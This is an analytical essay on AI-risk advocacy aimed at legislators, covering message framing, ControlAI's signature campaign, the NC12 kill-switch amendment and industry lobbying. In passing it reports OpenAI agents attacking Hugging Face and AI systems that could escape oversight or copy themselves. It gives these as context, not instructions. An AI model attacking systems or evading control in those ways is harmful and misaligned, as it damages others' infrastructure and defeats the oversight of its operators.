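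Candour also requires speakers to convey their own uncertainty. Soares believes that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die, and he is being honest when he says so. A briefer who thinks the chance is 10% would mislead people if she spoke with his certainty because it sounded braver.

The Engagious script narrows the disagreement, because it starts with jobs and moves on to AI threatening humanity in the same session. Soares's objection about time applies to a campaign that spends years on deepfakes before mentioning superintelligence, but hardly to one that reaches the larger threat in half an hour. PauseAI similarly combines existing harms and extinction risk in its street campaigning. *One year of PauseAI UK* argues that large numbers of citizens should "boldly advocate" a pause, and describes the joint march with a group focused on existing harms as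 a great success.

### Could a message about jobs win the wrong law?

Soares's third reason is the most important one for legislators, because people who fear different things want different remedies. *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* describes a King's College London survey of the public, workers, employers and students, including 2,000 members of the general public. Seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that more than half of every group supported guaranteed retraining for displaced workers and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. A government could adopt both policies without affecting whether anyone loses control of a powerful system.

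| Policy | The worry that leads to it most naturally | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, or a tax on replacing workers | Jobs | None directly |
| Age limits for companion chatbots | Children | None directly |
| Limits on data centres' use of water and power | Bills and the environment | Might slow development, or move it elsewhere |
| Reports of serious incidents | Almost any | Helps officials to notice trouble early |
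| Tests before release | Almost any | Helps, but misses harm during development |
| A ban on superintelligence | Extinction | Addresses it directly |

Suppose a message about jobs persuades 30 people in every 100 to write to their representative, and three of them ask for limits on training the most powerful models. A message about extinction persuades only eight to write, but five of them ask for those limits. A campaigner who measured only willingness to write would choose the jobs message, even though it produces fewer requests for limits. If the jobs message also told people which law to ask for, and a third of the 30 agreed, it would produce ten requests.

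I made these figures up, but campaigners do sometimes name the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI commission to oppose preemption* cites lost jobs, chatbots that flirt with children and rising electricity bills, then asks Democrats to oppose preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws. If preemption were defeated, a state law on catastrophic risks would survive along with one on chatbots, so people who signed for their children's sake would also be protecting measures that extinction campaigners want.

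Engagious found that people backed moderate measures, including testing, incident reports and a kill switch, whatever they thought about catastrophe. In the King's College London survey, two-thirds wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development. So the worry that a message about jobs leads only to retraining schemes looks exaggerated when the proposed measure helps with several dangers.

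Leaving out extinction is a bigger problem for a ban on superintelligence or strict limits on training, because only the risk of extinction justifies them. In negotiations, a legislator who supports a bill because it protects children from chatbots would have no reason to resist an amendment that keeps the rules on chatbots and deletes the rules on training. If she has never heard the argument about loss of control, she may not realize why the deleted rules mattered.

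Leading with extinction can also produce the wrong law, because a legislator alarmed by AI's power may vote for measures meant to win an arms race or settle for requiring tests before release. Naming the remedy is therefore as important when advocates begin with extinction as when they begin with jobs.

A direct test would randomly assign people to read about jobs, about extinction, about both in the Engagious order, or about something unrelated. It would then ask about several specific laws, offer a real petition for each, and repeat the questions a month later. It should also ask whether people would still accept a weakened version of the bill. None of the researchers here has published such an experiment, though it need not be expensive. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for its own experiment.

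## Do legislators act on what they are told?

A legislator who believes a warning about AI risk can publicly endorse it, raise it in a debate or try to change a law. ControlAI has the fullest record of how many do, because García Martínez and her colleagues ask legislators for a signature at their British briefings.

In May 2025, García Martínez estimated that about one in three briefed parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, which asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which lgonza co-wrote. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

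The staffers and MPs who predicted that nobody would sign a text containing "extinction" were wrong, and García Martínez admits that she half believed them at times. But the statement is easier to sign than the word suggests, because signatories only report that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have said preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. The only danger they assert themselves is to national and global security.

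In February 2026, García Martínez said the campaign was spreading faster and faster. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, she said, the next 30 or 40 came at a steady pace, and after that supporters began introducing her to colleagues. But the campaign gained about 100 signatures in its first year, or roughly eight a month, and about 25 in the following five months, or five a month. Perhaps the most willing had already signed, or the staff were spending more time on debates and amendments.

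ControlAI held over 160 meetings and reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support its campaign signed after a meeting. That is roughly 80 people. About 45 others signed by email or before their meeting, so a good part of the campaign's support did not result from a briefing.

### Eight other campaigns

The forum analysis compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent political history. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on the draft. The writers disclose all of this and publish their figures for others to criticise.

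Two of the eight campaigns are hardly comparable, because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. The three closest matches asked legislators to put their names to a particular demand. The annual rates below are calculated from the totals in the analysis.

| Campaign | Demand | Signatories | Time taken | Signatories a year | MPs a year |
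|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246, of them 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI recruited legislators overall about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but the two campaigns recruited MPs at the same speed. The other two campaigns recruited MPs more than twice as fast as either. MPs matter most here because the Commons usually prevails over the Lords. The analysis also gives the 125 legislators as about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but the share is nearer 7%, since there are 650 MPs, roughly 800 peers and 279 members of the devolved legislatures.

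ControlAI had a harder start than the others. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had adopted a net zero target. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and about three people doing this work, and only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, had signed a warning about AI extinction risk. It did well for a small group with an unfamiliar message, but it has not yet won a law, whereas The Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

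### What nobody can tell from the sign-up rate

Parliamentarians who agree to spend 45 minutes on AI are more curious about it than those who ignore the email, so the signing rate would probably be lower among the others. There is also no control group. Some of the people who signed after a meeting might have signed after reading one page, as dozens of others apparently did.

Signing is also easy for MPs. The statement asks the government to do something it had already promised, so a Labour MP can support it without annoying anybody and an opposition MP can support it gladly. The analysis rates signing the statement as a demanding request, but it rates adding a name to an early day motion, the parliamentary petition that the Big Ask used, as a low commitment. The two requests seem to differ little.

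Nobody varied the framing either. García Martínez delivers much the same pitch each time, so we can't compare her results with those of a pitch that starts with jobs or leaves out extinction. A trial comparing pitches would have needed more meetings than she has held. If ControlAI had split its 160 meetings between two versions, luck alone could easily have made the sign-up rates differ by up to 15 percentage points. The record shows that a blunt message puts off few curious legislators, but a softer one might have won more signatures or fewer.

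### From signatures to an amendment

Legislators' actions after signing are better evidence than their signatures, because they take more effort. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025), the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. It took place in Westminster Hall, where a minister has to reply but MPs cannot vote on the subject. In January 2026, peers raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium.

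Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, has gone furthest. On 18 March 2026 he and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for services such as energy, water and data centres. Sobel had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. Its 11 co-sponsors included John McDonnell of Labour and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, who disagree on most other issues.

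The amendment, called new clause 12 or NC12, would have allowed the government to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers". He could then order a data centre, or an AI system running in one, to shut down. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) contains the full text. Before acting, he would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

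1. There was a breach or failure in an important computer network.
2. An AI system deployed by a data centre had caused it or contributed to it.
3. It was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

He would have had to explain himself to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could have cancelled or changed some of the enforcement measures. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and rehearse using it.

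Sobel and ControlAI both claimed more for NC12 than its text supports. On 2 June 2026, Sobel told the Commons that the kill switch would cover AI-driven cyberattacks and "the development of superintelligent AI that is utilising UK data centres" (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). But under NC12, a system counts as deployed only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The Secretary of State could not have used the shutdown power against a superintelligence that a company was still training and had shown to nobody. Nor would the power have covered the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

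NC12 mentions superintelligence only in a separate duty to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an emergency. The text doesn't define the term, but uses it as an example of AI systems that can escape human oversight and upend international stability, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* nevertheless says that NC12 "defines" superintelligence and could be the first law to do so.

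The government had already resisted this kind of change. When MPs examined the bill in committee in February 2026, the government side called the bill "technology-agnostic" and said the government was dealing with AI risks mainly "at the point of use", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The MP who had proposed an AI amendment that day withdrew it. On 16 June the Commons debated NC12 with more than 40 other proposals, and Sobel spoke. MPs then voted on three of the proposals and rejected each by at least 84 votes, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. MPs did not vote on NC12, and the bill passed without a further vote.

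The campaign then moved to the Lords. On 14 July, the day after OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face and before the attack was public, the Earl of Effingham complained for the Conservatives that AI "does not appear to feature" in the bill. The minister had just explained that the bill would let the Secretary of State give orders to regulated organisations, including large data centres, when national security was at risk (Westminster Brief). It is unclear whether such an order could shut down an AI model. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones has since proposed an explicit kill switch, which he called a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). He and Baroness Kidron also proposed an amendment solely to find out whether one of the bill's definitions covers generative AI models (UK Parliament, list of amendments).

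Sobel has urged the Lords to take up his proposal this autumn. Time is short, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton expected the bill to become law by the end of 2026, and the Commons can remove anything the Lords insert. Sobel has also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drew up to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. Bills that individual members introduce very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

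### Canada and the United States

One ControlAI employee met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months, and the campaign says this led to a series of parliamentary hearings. The witnesses ControlAI (2026) names, including Connor Leahy, Max Tegmark, Malo Bourgon and ControlAI's founder, are all worried about extinction. The hearings gave MPs a thorough account of the argument, but an MP who wanted to test it would also have needed to hear from someone like Narayanan or LeCun. ControlAI has since begun asking Canadian lawmakers to support a prohibition.

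In Washington, ControlAI has mostly briefed staff. According to the forum analysis, it had met 18 members of Congress (3%) in about nine months.

At a House hearing on competition with China in the summer of 2025, Republican Dusty Johnson said the testimony about AI had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* took the hearing as a sign that Washington had begun to understand. But that same week, Congress seemed ready to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which it later rejected.

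In April 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and think tanks. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". According to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and asked the government to fund serious safety research. Another Republican, Eric Burlison, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Others brought up pornographic fakes, the war with Iran and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat from Florida, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible safeguards in place.

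Some members have proposed laws. At the 2025 hearing, Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about the risks of automating AI research, and a year later he and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu had signed a warning about extinction before ControlAI became a lobbying force. Both sponsors were therefore interested in the danger well before the Hugging Face attack gave them an occasion to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had earlier proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for tests that look for signs of loss of control. Hinton's private briefing in September 2026 came after all of these bills, none of which had become law by early October.

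### When legislators repeat the message

García Martínez wants arguments that legislators can repeat, and some do repeat them. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech of 8 January 2026, in which he called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". The signatories of the 2023 statement had made a weaker claim, that preventing extinction should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Fairfax kept closer to the words of his other source, Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, quoting his warning of "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that may evade human control (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026)).

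In the December debate, another MP warned that unless governments regulated AI in time, they would lose any chance of getting it "back under control" (Westminster Brief). This fairly summarises what advocates believe, though the MP immediately added that it "might" be too late and soon turned to data centres' electricity use.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said at the 2025 hearing that he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be "aligned with human values", which he called common sense. He understood the goal, but nobody yet knows how to meet it, so strict enforcement would amount to a ban, which may not be what he intended. He also said that nobody should release an AI until we know it is safe, but that rule would not prevent harm during testing.

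Advocates sometimes change legislators' words. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, told a witness at the 2025 hearing that "your testimony makes clear that" superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats we face. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book If Anyone Builds It quotes her remark under *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* but omits those five words. Without them, she appears to be giving her own view rather than summarizing the witness's testimony. She may well agree with the witness, since she went on to ask what would happen if China or Russia lost control of their systems. But a briefer who shows another legislator the shortened quotation is presenting a stronger endorsement than Tokuda gave.

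The same page quotes a speaker who said that experts had declared AI a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The experts had ranked the two as priorities but had not compared the size of the risks. The page also quotes a politician who rejected the ban on state AI laws, refusing to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell has spent years telling people that *Terminator* is the wrong picture. Yet this politician was deciding how to vote on a bill, while many who describe the risk more accurately have only made speeches. The politician also objected that the ban would destroy federalism, and might have rejected it for that reason alone.

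### What else might have moved them

In these two years, legislators learned about AI from events and company announcements as well as from campaigners. The Hugging Face attack probably explains some of the later interest, though not NC12, which MPs had proposed four months earlier. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel used the attack to argue for his kill switch and warned that it would be the first of many unless Parliament acted. At the April roundtable in Washington, many members were worried by Anthropic's announcement that it was restricting access to its Mythos model, because the model could apparently break into the systems of banks and government agencies.

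García Martínez herself names two outside causes. AI tools had begun producing sexualised fake images on a large scale, which led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing laws were good enough. People could also see the technology changing around them, and she was taken aback the first time she saw a self-driving car on her street. McCallum's warning is a further cause, since a Conservative peer may trust MI5 more than a campaign group.

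Emails from constituents seem to have done less than meetings. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails. According to the forum analysis, these led to five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, while about half of the meetings led to a signature. The emails may also have had other effects, such as persuading an MP to accept a meeting, and García Martínez thinks they made the subject more noticeable in Parliament.

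These causes all favour what campaigners want, but AI companies have mostly pushed the other way. The forum analysis counted 530 recorded meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of them, or about five a week. In that department's AI meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside the industry had 28 combined. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister across all departments.

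García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors have been raising up to $200 million to influence the 2026 US elections. She also cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Amazon and Alphabet also lobby on taxes, warehouses and competition law, so only some of those lobbyists were working on AI.

We can't infer from the number of meetings that companies talked ministers out of regulating. Ministers also meet companies to discuss investment and how hospitals could use AI, and the forum analysis accepts that such meetings are not in themselves evidence of undue influence. The government also said it rejected AI amendments because the cyber bill should apply to all technologies alike. But ministers decide which amendments the government supports, and ControlAI has concentrated on people who don't make that decision.

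### Have they heard the argument at all?

Some people who brief policymakers think the dispute over wording matters little because most of their listeners have never heard the argument in any form. One of them, who meets ministerial advisers and senior civil servants in Europe, guesses that about 2% know enough to have an opinion, 10% have heard something, mostly from people who dismiss the risk, and 88% have never discussed it. Nobody has surveyed the officials to check these impressions. Advocates searched the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on governing AI and found that fewer than 1% mentioned existential risk and about 7% raised loss of control in a broader sense. A search for exact phrases misses some submissions, and organisations that worry about extinction may have chosen not to mention it.

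García Martínez cites similar evidence from an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024, Mass_Driver met staff from at least five congressional offices who were very surprised to learn that whistleblower laws did not protect employees of AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for something explaining what a data centre is. He estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and thinks the ratio should be reversed.

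More meetings would probably win more signatures than a better pitch. ControlAI's 160 meetings won about 78 signatures. If a better pitch had raised the sign-up rate from 48.5% to 60%, the same meetings would have won 96, a gain of 18. Another 160 meetings with the old pitch would add more than that if over 11.5% of the new listeners signed, which seems achievable even if they were far less curious than the first group. No pitch can do much more than double a rate of 48.5%, but ControlAI has met fewer than one in ten of Britain's parliamentarians, so there is more room to add meetings. However, a better pitch would take almost no extra time, while another 160 meetings might take a year.

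The argument works less well for ministers. As technology secretary, Peter Kyle warned an audience in Munich about systems that act with little human instruction. The government's AI Security Institute tests models for the ability to copy themselves, and ministers have repeatedly answered questions in the Lords about whether they would prohibit superintelligence. They have heard the argument but still have not introduced the binding rules that the 125 signatories asked for. Another introductory briefing is unlikely to change that. A campaigner would first have to find out why ministers are holding back, which is difficult with only one ministerial meeting on record.
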